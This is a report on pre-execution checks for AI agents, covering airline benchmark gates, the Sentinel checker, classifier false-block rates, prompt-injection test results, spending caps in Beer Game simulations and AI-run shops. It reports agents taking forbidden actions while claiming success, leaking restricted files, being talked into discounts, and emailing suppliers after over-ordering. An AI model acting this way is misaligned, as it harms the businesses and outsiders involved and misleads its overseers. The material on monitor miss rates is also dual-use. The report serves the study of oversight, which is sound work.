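A gate that is too slow causes some of the same problems as one that has stopped working. How long a check takes depends mostly on what performs it.

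| Kind of check | Time added |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules on structured data, in the robot simulation | Under 0.001 milliseconds |
| Safety condition inside a database write, in ShiftGuard | 0.19 milliseconds (median) |
| Approval and facts checked at the write, by Santos-Grueiro's system | 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds |
| Language model reasoning about the rules, in the supermarket trial | 650 milliseconds |
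| A manager | Minutes to days |

The database figures come from tests with little or no network distance between the program and the database, so checking against a database in another city would take longer. None of the automatic checks slows a purchasing agent much. An agent that takes 200 actions and waits 650 milliseconds for each check waits a little over two minutes in total.

A fixed rule or a nearby database check is fast enough for equipment that has to act every 10 milliseconds, but 65 deadlines would have passed by the time a language model answered. The operator can't rely on average times, because a check that is usually fast may still miss some deadlines. In ShiftGuard, the database's strictest general-purpose protection took 0.68 milliseconds at the median, but one write in twenty took more than 1.11 milliseconds. The operator needs to set a time limit for the check and decide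 whether, if the check exceeds it, the equipment should go ahead with the action, stop or hand over to a backup controller. Some equipment, such as the drone in the air, can't stop safely.

Slow checks also make stale data more likely. If relevant changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of *t* seconds is

1 − e^(−λt).

If a relevant change happens once a minute on average, the chance of one occurring between the check and the action is about 0.008 percent for a gap of 5 milliseconds and 1.1 percent for 650 milliseconds. If a manager takes ten minutes to approve an order, a change in the meantime is almost certain.

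The operator can reduce this risk by adding a fast check when the order goes out, which confirms that the price, budget and warehouse space still match what the manager approved. If they don't, the order returns to her with the change marked. She can still take as long as she needs to judge whether the purchase is sensible.

When an action can't wait even for a shared database, the operator can divide the limit in advance. The retailer's two purchasing agents might each get $5,000 of the $10,000 that they may spend in a week without approval, and each agent's gate would keep its own total. The agents then can't exceed the limit together, and neither gate has to check the other's total. This causes more false blocks, because one agent may have to wait for a manager while the other's allowance goes unused.

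## Trials of checks on AI agents

Even with correct rules and current data, a gate improves an agent's work only if the agent would otherwise break those rules and can still do something useful after the gate blocks an action. Researchers test this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a gate.

### An airline agent with four gates

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's software carries out any properly formed command, even one that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a booking that the customer has no right to cancel. The agent may then report success.

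Without gates, the model gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6 percent of 250 runs, five for each of 50 tasks. In 78 percent of the failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error, so a reviewer who searched the logs for error messages would have missed these runs. The agent succeeded all five times on only 8 percent of tasks, so trying a task once revealed little about the agent's reliability.

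The researchers then added four gates, each a short piece of ordinary code that read the database before a change went through. The gates blocked cancellations the policy rules out, incorrect baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record the agent hadn't read. The agent received a reason each time and could try something else.

Success rose to 42.0 percent, and the share of tasks that succeeded all five times rose from 8 to 26 percent. In a repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition, success rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent, almost the same gain. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the repeat used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on other tasks.

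### Where the gain came from

A gate can change the outcome of a run only if it refuses something. Reddy and colleagues express this as

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks.

At least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, success rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group therefore accounts for about 10 points of the overall 12.4-point gain. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they led the agent toward violations, so an operator whose customers rarely ask for anything forbidden would probably gain much less than 12 points.

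In one task, a customer gives false details to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates correctly refused in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate worked because it checked the booking rather than relying on what the customer said. In another task, the agent kept proposing changes that the gate blocked, and it failed all five times. The gate prevented a wrong record, but the customer still didn't get the right result.

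Some of the gain may come from the reasons the agent received rather than from the refusals. Reddy and colleagues didn't test a gate that refused actions without giving reasons, or a prompt that stated the same rules more forcefully.

### One gate at 100 percent precision, another at 5

Reddy and colleagues also measured gate precision, the share of refusals that were correct, for the four gates and for a fifth gate they had tried and left out.

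| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |

The cancellation gate uses only facts stored in the database, such as the fare, the insurance, the time of booking and whether the customer has already flown. The baggage gate must calculate how many free bags a cabin class and membership level allow. Forty of the baggage gate's 42 refusals blocked changes that were part of the correct solution. Reddy and colleagues don't identify the fault, but an error in such a calculation would repeatedly block ordinary requests, because the same code runs each time.

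Across all five gates, 257 of 320 refusals (80 percent) were correct. An operator who looked only at this overall rate would miss how the baggage gate's rate differed from it.

The 100 percent figure may overstate how accurate the refusals were, because the researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's model solution also left out the change. A gate that refused a permitted but unnecessary change would therefore be scored as correct. The last column of the table is weaker evidence. Success fell only when the cancellation gate was removed, but the uncertainty in the main result spans 17 points, so differences of 2 to 6 points may be noise. The cancellation gate's 161 correct refusals are stronger evidence in its favor.

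### Tools that enforce their own rules

The same gates would have added little if the airline's own software had checked changes against the policy. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools reject many forbidden changes and return an error, so the record stays correct and the agent learns of the problem. Adding gates there reduced the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. That difference could be due to chance, and most of it came from a coding error that made a gate block corrected retries.

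A second comparison used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The gate never fired, and the success rate was 52.5 percent without it and 51.0 percent with it. An operator who controls the tool can often build the rule into the tool instead of using a separate gate.

Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark on which gates might help, but found none that met all their conditions: the tools permit forbidden changes, a program can decide whether a change breaks the rules, the scoring examines the final record, and the tasks tempt the agent to break the rules. Their positive result therefore comes from a single simulated airline.

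### Tests on newer models

When Reddy and colleagues also tried the four gates with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. They ran this test only once, and the data are consistent with a true gain anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, about half as many as with gpt-4o-mini. On three tasks where they fired, GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates.

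Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built their own gate from the same airline policy and tested it on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With the older and larger one, Qwen3-235B, the success rate rose from 39 to 54 percent. The gate let no rule-breaking change through, but 35 percent of runs still contained a wrong change, down from 54 percent. The remaining wrong changes broke none of the gate's rules, so a reviewer would have had to find them.

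The gate made no difference to the newer Qwen3.6-35B. Only 3.5 percent of its runs contained anything the gate could have stopped.

Qwen3-235B's success rate rose to 52 percent when it was shown the relevant information without any enforcement, almost as high as with the gate. Zhang and colleagues examined this more closely by giving progressively stronger help to a simulated procurement assistant, which had to complete each of ten steps once, in the right order, while the user changed the plan.

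| Share of projects completed without error | Conversation only | Accurate checklist | Instruction at each turn | Instruction and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |

Even an accurate checklist helped little, because the models often repeated steps it showed as done. The gate made the two models almost equally reliable. But when the larger model reasoned before each reply, the gate's advantage over instructions was small enough to be due to chance.

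The gate worked well only when its own record of the project was accurate. When the researchers introduced about one error per project into that record, success fell from 98 to 72 percent, and with six or seven errors it fell to 6 percent. In a different benchmark, the gate had to judge from free text whether a task was due. With Qwen3.6-35B, it refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct, and success fell from 63 to 55 percent. A rule that needs this much interpretation may do more harm as a gate than as advice to the agent.

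The best recent comparison using the leading companies' models concerns prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0 percent of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8 percent when Codex's automated reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's newest models, 0.09 percent succeeded without checks before execution and none succeeded with them. The test left out some of the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Still, as in the airline results, the checks helped most where the agent made more mistakes.

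Stronger models still break rules when they lack the facts, as they did in Santos-Grueiro's tests when an approval had silently lapsed.

### What the agent could not see

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies this problem in ordinary office work. In one case, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may read. Neither the file's name nor anything the tools return reveals the restriction, so the agent shares all three.

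The researchers, at the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 cases with a hidden violation and 60 safe ones. They tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models and had people examine every run. Each model committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The instructions encouraged violations by telling the agent to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions.

Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95 to 41 percent of the risky runs. With the rules added, violations ranged from 15 in 60 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 in 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. A model could learn from the rules that some files were restricted, but not which ones. A filter that searched outgoing text for signs such as dollar amounts or the word "salary" had similar trouble and caught only 40 percent of the violations.

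Wu and Gong's own checker, Sentinel, has a fuller record of the organisation, which lists who each contact is and whether they still work there, who may read each document, and who belongs to each project. Before an action such as sending an email, Sentinel works in four steps.

1. It translates the action into changes to the record, such as "information from this document reaches this person".
2. It makes those changes on a temporary copy.
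3. It tests the copy against seven rules.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user for clarification.

Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. For example, an agent is allowed to read a document meant for partners and then a confidential financial report. If it then tries to email a summary of both to an outside partner, Sentinel adds a link from each document to the partner, finds that the link from the financial report breaks a rule, and blocks the email.

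The check blocked 267 of the 304 runs that contained a violation (88 percent) and 5 of the 295 that did not (1.7 percent), for a precision of 98 percent. In 10 of the 37 violations it missed, it asked for clarification, so a user might still have stopped the action.

These figures depend on favourable conditions. Wu and Gong designed the rules around the same eight kinds of violation that the test contains, and they gave Sentinel every fact it needed. In a separate experiment, they removed people and documents from its record at random. Sentinel caught every violation with the full record, 87 percent with a tenth of the entries missing, and 52 percent with half missing. It never wrongly blocked an action, so an operator who watched only for complaints about wrong refusals would not notice the missing entries.

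### The same verdict before and after

Wu and Gong ran Sentinel on completed runs, and then simulated running it before each action. The verdicts were identical for all 2,975 tool calls in the 1,134 runs, but only a check beforehand can prevent harm. For example, it can stop an engineer from receiving private pay guidance, whereas a later check can only detect that the engineer already has it.

Even a check that runs in time achieves nothing if the system ignores the result. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) made an agent's existing safety warnings stop it instead of only appearing in a log. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48 to 11 percent, and the warnings stopped about 2 percent of harmless tasks.

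The verdicts were identical because Sentinel applies a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A real reviewer may not have the same inputs. If a contact leaves the company on Friday, a reviewer who checks the current staff list on Monday would wrongly flag an email sent to her on Thursday. To reproduce the gate's verdict, the reviewer needs the facts as they stood when the agent acted.

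The equivalence also covers only the judgement of actions that the agent proposed. After a refusal, the agent would have done something else, and a recording of a run without refusals can't show what that would have been. The equivalence doesn't apply if the person judging uses later information, such as sales figures that would reveal a poor order by the retailer's agent.

### False-block rates and what they count

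Reported rates of false blocks vary widely.

| Check | Setting | Acceptable cases blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' robot gate | Simulated actions, clear-cut rules | 0 of 493 actions |
| Claude Code's classifier, tested by Anthropic | Employees' real coding work | 0.4% of actions |
| Sentinel, tested by Wu and Gong | Invented office, complete records | 5 of 295 runs (1.7%) |
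| ActPlane | Coding agents, rules from real projects | 18 of 76 sequences (24%) |

The same product's error rate can vary greatly with the setting. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of Claude Code's classifier on 128 server-maintenance requests that varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. The system blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (19.8 percent) and let through 115 of 142 unacceptable ones (81 percent). Some of those actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows certain types automatically. An AI model also helped decide which actions were acceptable, and another judge might have classified some differently.

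Error rates also depend on how readily a check blocks actions. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. According to Anthropic, the second step reduces the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent, but increases the share of the agent's real oversteps missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent.

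Better rules can reduce both missed violations and unnecessary interruptions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested gates built from decision models, a type of AI model introduced in September 2026 that returns probabilities without writing text. One such model, Jev 1.14, checked each action against 23 rules in about 120 milliseconds. With one-sentence rules, it interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6 percent). When each rule also had examples of what it did and didn't cover, it interrupted only 12 (4.8 percent), and the share of violations it detected rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent. On a second set of scenarios, which included 60 harmless actions, interruptions of those actions fell from 15 to 4.

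The first version interrupted so much work because the rules' errors added up. Each rule wrongly flagged only 2.5 percent of the cases it should have passed, but if 23 such rules erred independently, together they would interrupt 44 percent of harmless actions. The actions in the test were synthetic. Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes a gate of this kind.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recordings of agents' work. Each rule flags a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion, unless an approval comes before it. The rules fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent) and in 70 percent of successful attacks.

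The recordings contain no approvals, because the user in that benchmark states the task once and says nothing more. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged actions in 79 percent of harmless runs in the banking tasks, which involve paying people, compared with 11 percent in the travel tasks. When the researchers replaced the payment rule with one that flagged only payees missing from the account's earlier records, the share of harmless banking runs it flagged fell from 44 to 24 percent. The new rule still flagged 70 percent of successful attacks, down from 79 percent.

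Kekatos and colleagues never ran an agent with these rules enforced, so 29.3 percent measures how often the rules would have fired, not how much work they would have prevented. They consider that rate too high for blocking actions before they execute, but suitable for choosing which runs a person should review.

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because the studies count different things. The 0.4 percent is per action and the 29.3 percent is per run. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.4 percent per action would give about a 29 percent chance of at least one error in a run of 86 harmless actions. Zheng and colleagues measured the 80 percent rate for ShiftGuard's version guard on harmless data changes that they deliberately timed to interfere.

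A check's precision, the share of its refusals that are correct, depends on how often agents attempt dangerous actions, so an operator can't rely on a figure from someone else's trial. With the error rates of Claude Code's classifier, 81 percent of refusals would be correct if one action in 50 were dangerous, but only 17 percent if one in 1,000 were.

### No direct comparison with review

These trials compare a gate with no gate, a prompt or another gate, but none compares a gate with a realistic process of later review. In a simulation, every loss an ungated agent causes is permanent, whereas a company with competent reviewers would recover some of the money and correct some of the records.

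The closest thing to a field comparison is Anthropic's study of real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model judged that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where people approved actions themselves and 2.4 percent of those where a classifier did. Users had chosen their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both settings check actions before they execute, so the study doesn't compare checking beforehand with reviewing afterwards.

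A direct trial would randomly assign the same kinds of task to an agent whose actions are checked before they execute and to one whose reviewers could reverse its actions afterwards. It would have to run long enough for reviewers to find errors and try to undo them. Researchers could then compare the remaining losses, the work each arrangement delayed or prevented, and the staff time each took.

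## Evidence from supply chains

In most of the trials so far, a rule either allowed an action or forbade it. An order for goods can follow every rule and still cause large losses, because the supplier reacts to it and the supplier's own supplier reacts in turn. Researchers measure those losses in simulated supply chains, where they can run the same agents with and without a limit on orders and compare the total cost.

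### The Beer Game

Management schools have used one such simulation, the Beer Game, since the 1960s. A factory supplies a distributor, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from their supplier, and the factory decides how many to brew. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. The players try to keep the chain's total cost low, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer knows what customers are buying.

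Customers buy four cases of beer a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. This one change is usually enough to disrupt the supply chain. The retailer runs short and orders more, but nothing extra arrives for three weeks, so it orders more again. The wholesaler takes these orders for real demand and adds a margin of its own. Eventually all the beer arrives, and orders drop to almost nothing. The growth of these swings from the retailer up to the factory is called the *bullwhip effect*. People cause much of it by forgetting orders that haven't arrived yet, and *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research in which AI agents made the same mistake.

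In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents. Each agent received figures for its stock, unfilled orders, and latest orders and deliveries, and replied with one number. The researchers ran the game 30 times in each setting, with the same customer demand every time.

### Orders that change from run to run

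The agents' orders varied across the 30 games, whereas a fixed ordering formula would have produced the same orders every time. With the small model Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed only slightly between games, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences also grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this growth in run-to-run variation *agent bullwhip*. It persisted when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't explain it.

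A simplified model in the paper shows how small differences grow. Each player forecasts demand, giving weight λ to the latest order it has received, and aims to have enough beer in stock and on order to cover θ weeks of that forecast. Each step up the chain then multiplies the variance of orders by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Suppose λ is 0.2 and θ is 3, and the wholesaler receives an order that is one case larger than usual. It replaces that case. Its forecast also rises by 0.2, which raises its target by 0.6, so it orders 1.6 extra cases. Variance depends on squares, so this order contributes 1.6², or 2.56. Small corrections in later weeks add 0.04, giving Γ = 2.6.

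Now suppose demand is constant but each agent's target varies randomly with a variance of 1. This adds 2 to the variance of the agent's own orders, because any extra case it orders one week makes its next order one case smaller.

| Player | Smallest possible variance of orders |
|---|---|
| Retailer | 2 |
| Wholesaler | 2 + 2.6 × 2 = 7.2 |
| Distributor | 2 + 2.6 × 7.2 = 20.7 |
| Factory | 2 + 2.6 × 20.7 = 55.9 |

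The factory's orders vary by about 7.5 cases either way (the square root of 55.9) and the retailer's by 1.4, although all four agents are equally erratic. Real agents don't follow this formula, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict actual orders.

### A spending cap, voting and training

Long and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, voting, they asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. This did not make the orders more consistent. Voting cancels random errors, but these agents made systematic ones, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring beer already on its way.

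The second remedy was a spending cap. Each agent had a fixed budget for the whole game and could not place an order that exceeded what was left. The cap is an execution-time check, and it is path-dependent because it counts earlier orders.

The third was training. The researchers had the model play groups of games with randomly generated demand, then adjusted it to favour the decisions that led to lower costs than others in the group. They then tested it on the standard game without a cap.

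| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The cap cut the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) by more than half, the average cost by 22 percent and the worst cost by 45 percent. With 30 games in each setting, the changes in the average and the variation are too large to be chance, but the change in the worst cost is less certain because the worst cost comes from a single game. Still, the cap saved about $350 on average and almost $1,300 in the worst case, so a firm that worries about tail cost would value it at more than its average saving.

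Training reduced costs further, and adding the cap to the trained model saved little more. The trained agents never ordered as many as 100 cases at once, so the cap had few extreme orders to stop. The airline gates in the previous section likewise helped most with agents that made more mistakes.

Long and colleagues credit the training's success to feedback about the whole chain's costs, but their results don't quite show this. They tried four ways of scoring decisions and reported the one that worked best, which judged each decision by that player's own later costs. All four players shared a single model, which learned from the experience of every position. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain's costs were higher than with no training. The benefit may therefore come from practising every position. Either way, the training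 needs cost data from every company in the chain, which competitors or even trading partners may not want to share.

### Why the same cap saved 3 percent and 22 percent

Elsewhere the paper reports that the cap reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by only 3 percent, from $728 to $708. That figure comes from a 20-week game, whereas the 22 percent comes from the 25-week game. The detailed results for the shorter game list the model as Qwen2.5 3B, so either that label is wrong or the two figures come from different models.

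The length of the game probably matters a good deal. Making the game five weeks, or a quarter, longer raised the average cost from $2,142 to $3,927 with the model GPT-5 mini, and from $2,080 to $4,026 with Llama 4 Maverick. The cost almost doubled, as one would expect if errors build up over time. A cap can prevent more of these errors in a long game, so an operator who tries one for only a few weeks might underestimate its benefit.

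In the 20-week game, the cap cut costs by 25 percent with GPT-5 mini, 41 percent with Llama 4 Maverick and 39 percent with the older GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini with a cap cost $4,351, about twice as much as GPT-5 mini without one, so an operator using the older model would have saved more by switching to GPT-5 mini than by adding a cap. With the Qwen model, telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7 percent without blocking any actions, compared with 3 percent for the cap.

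The study's prompt has a slot for budget information, so the agents probably knew their limit. Long and colleagues didn't separate the effect of knowing the limit from the effect of enforcing it, and they don't report how often the limit stopped an order.

The paper reports that AI agents with a cap and shared demand data had costs 80 percent lower than human teams. The human teams were students, though the paper cites earlier research in which managers did about as well as students. A bigger problem is that a few disastrous games dominate the human average. The 11 student teams in the 20-week comparison had an average cost of $3,207 but a median of $1,735, and the best team's $695.50 was close to the best AI set-up's $652. Measured against the median, the AI saving is 62 percent. GPT-5 mini without any help had costs 33 percent below the human average but above the median. This comparison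 is between agents and people, so it doesn't measure what the cap contributed.

### A cap set with hindsight

The cap on each agent's purchases was twice what customers would buy over the whole game. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so each agent could buy about 368, if the budget counts cases. The researchers could calculate this cap because they had chosen the demand. A real firm has only a forecast, and companies further up the chain may not know what customers are buying now.

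Suppose a firm expected customers to keep buying four cases a week, or 100 over the game, and set its cap at 200. If demand instead rose to 12 cases a week from week 5, an agent that ordered exactly what customers bought would have four cases left to order in week 20 and none after that. Customers would want 268 cases in total, so the gate would block orders for 68 of them. Once the cap was reached, the wholesaler would receive no orders from the retailer and might cut its own orders just when the chain needed more beer.

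The same kind of cap can be too loose early in the game. With a budget of 368 cases, an agent could order 300 in week 6 and pass the check. A limit on each week's order would stop that, but someone would have to raise it whenever demand really grew. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose limit gives little protection and a tight one can prevent the right response to a shock. They report results for only one size of cap and one pattern of demand, so a firm can't use their study to work out how far wrong its forecast could be before the cap did more harm than good.

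A firm could tie the limit to recent sales, or hold large orders for a person who can tell a real shock from a panic. In the supermarket system that Bandara and colleagues tested, a person must review every change of supplier during a supplier disruption, whatever the order's value. The agents followed this temporary rule in all ten runs. The drawback is that requests pile up for managers when the firm most needs quick decisions.

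### Limits that agents rarely reached

Newer models still produce large swings, even under hard limits. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), agents ran four companies in a supply chain where customers bought about 12 units per period. No company could order more than 60 units at once (one truckload), spend more cash than it had, or exceed its supplier's capacity. Three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each made 288 decisions. The gate blocked one decision by DeepSeek, seven by GLM and one by GPT-6 Luna.

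Even so, the variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer, and 13 to 179 times at the far end of the chain. The agents often ordered nothing and then placed a large order, which a limit of five times normal demand easily allows. Amar didn't run the chain without limits, so the results don't show whether the swings would have been worse without them.

In half of the games, a fire stopped the last supplier's production for three periods. For comparison, Amar ran a textbook ordering formula, whose orders never hit a limit in the games without a fire. After a fire, its orders to rebuild stock exceeded the truck limit. The limit therefore did not reduce the formula's everyday swings and took effect only during the recovery. The truck's capacity made that refusal unavoidable, but a company that chose 60 units as its own policy would have slowed the recovery for no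 physical reason.

Amar's results also show why the number of games matters. In two runs with the same model, demand and fire, the variance at the far end of the chain was 8 times that of demand in one run and 134 times in the other. With three games per setting, Amar could not tell how the fire affected any particular model. Long and colleagues' averages are much more reliable because they come from 30 games.

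In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls returned no usable answer because of technical failures, and the software recorded each as an order for zero units and as a rule violation. Amar corrected this by counting failed calls separately. An operator who judges a gate by the actions it refuses also needs to count failed calls separately, or an outage will look like bad behaviour by the agent.

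### Embargoes, certification and carbon limits

Many of a supply chain's compliance constraints arrive as text, unlike a spending limit, which is a number. In *ReflectiChain*, Luo (2026) simulated a semiconductor supply chain of ten companies and about 30 routes. Each game included two to four of ten written rules, such as an embargo on one company, a ban on uncertified routes, or a limit of 500 units of carbon emissions.

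Luo gives the example of an export ban that closes a certified route. A language model breaks a feasibility constraint by proposing a different route that has no capacity. A program trained only on numerical rewards breaks a compliance constraint by continuing to use the closed route, because the ban exists only in text that the program never receives. ReflectiChain is designed to avoid both mistakes.

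1. A language model proposes several actions.
2. A language model scores how well each action complies with the written rules.
3. An ordinary program checks that the sender has the stock, the route has the capacity and the route is open. If not, the action's compliance score becomes zero.
4. A learned model of the supply chain forecasts the results five steps ahead.
5. The system adds 0.6 times the compliance score to 0.4 times the forecast reward and executes the action with the highest total.

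The system checks actions before they execute, and after every three steps it also reviews what happened and adjusts the language model.

The only hard test is in the third step, and it covers only feasibility. Whether a shipment complies with the embargo, the certification rule and the carbon limit depends on how a language model interprets them. A shipment that fails the hard test loses only the compliance part of its score, so it could in principle still be chosen if its forecast reward were high enough.

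| With the model DeepSeek-V3.2 | Compliance | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained on rewards alone | 60.7% | −0.20 |
| Language model answering directly | 68.3% | 2.11 |
| Language model searching several plans | 82.1% | 9.15 |
| ReflectiChain | 84.3% | 1.85 |

Luo does not define the last column, "TS", but it appears to measure how well the system did its job. ReflectiChain's task score was 80 percent lower than that of the language model searching several plans, and its compliance was 2.2 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance over five repetitions. Luo describes the lower task score as intended, because the formula gives more weight to compliance than to reward, but it may have come with no real gain in compliance. The paper's headline result, a 33 percent improvement, concerns the consistency of the written reasons for each action, which does not guarantee that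 the shipment is legal.

*From Topology to Trajectory* (Luo, 2026), an earlier paper on the same system, reported rewards 250 percent higher than those of the best language models in the comparison. That test used a smaller simulation, with six companies, and compared the system with different rivals. The two papers' results conflict on whether the system helps or hurts, so neither supports a firm estimate of how much compliance reduces performance.

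A simple gate could have enforced several of these rules exactly. Each route in the simulation is labelled as certified or not, so the program that checks capacity could have checked the label too. Checking the embargo requires comparing names against one company's name, and checking the carbon limit requires keeping a running total. In one of Luo's examples, a language model's reasoning treats a blocked route as grounds for an emergency exemption to deal with the embargoed company. A gate that compared names would have stopped the shipment regardless of this reasoning. Luo didn't test such a gate, so its effect on the task score is unknown.

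### Screening before shipment

Before goods leave, exporters compare the buyer, the recipient and other parties with government lists of sanctioned or restricted companies and people, and hold the shipment if a name matches. This check is well suited to being done before shipment because most of the work is searching a list, and because a reviewer who finds the problem later may be unable to recover the goods from another country.

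Searching for listed companies by name is difficult because two companies may have similar names, one company's name may be spelled several ways, and a listed company may buy through an intermediary. Screening software therefore flags possible matches for a person to judge. If one shipment in 10,000 were for a listed company and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, staff would clear about a hundred shipments for each one they stopped. If they began approving flagged shipments out of habit, as many users of coding agents do with their agents' actions, the check would lose much of its value.

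The lists also change, so an exporter that checked the buyer when it took the order has to check again at dispatch. Later review is still useful for finding information that wasn't available at the first check, such as evidence that an apparently ordinary buyer was acting for a listed one.

### A shop run by Claude

A much smaller test of these ideas involved real purchases. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. According to Anthropic, it priced metal cubes without researching their cost and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees and so qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount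 codes, but it brought them back within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in the project's second phase. Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic.

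These procedures were instructions in the prompt, so nothing outside the model stopped Claudius from skipping them. They arrived alongside newer models, better research tools and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic measured the shop's profits but has no figures for the procedures alone, so its view of how much they helped is a judgement by the company that makes the model.

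In the second phase, Claudius had to get approval for financial decisions from a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, and a reviewer of this kind adds little independent judgement.

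People caught some of what both agents missed. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A gate would have stopped the contract only if someone had thought to include that law. Claudius also could not make payments itself, so a person saw every purchase before any money moved. This execution-time check stayed in place throughout the second phase.

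Accounts of the project differ on how independent the agents were. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business with no human input. Anthropic's report says the agents needed a great deal of human support to stock the shelves and to get out of trouble with customers.

### A café with 120 eggs and no stove

Andon Labs has since given agents more freedom. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent decides what to sell and at what price. In Stockholm, an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café took in more than $5,700 after opening in mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

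Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's purchases, which included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When Mona makes a mistake, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. These corrections come after the fact and take up the time of people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Willison argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, which led to expensive emergency orders, and that it placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees.

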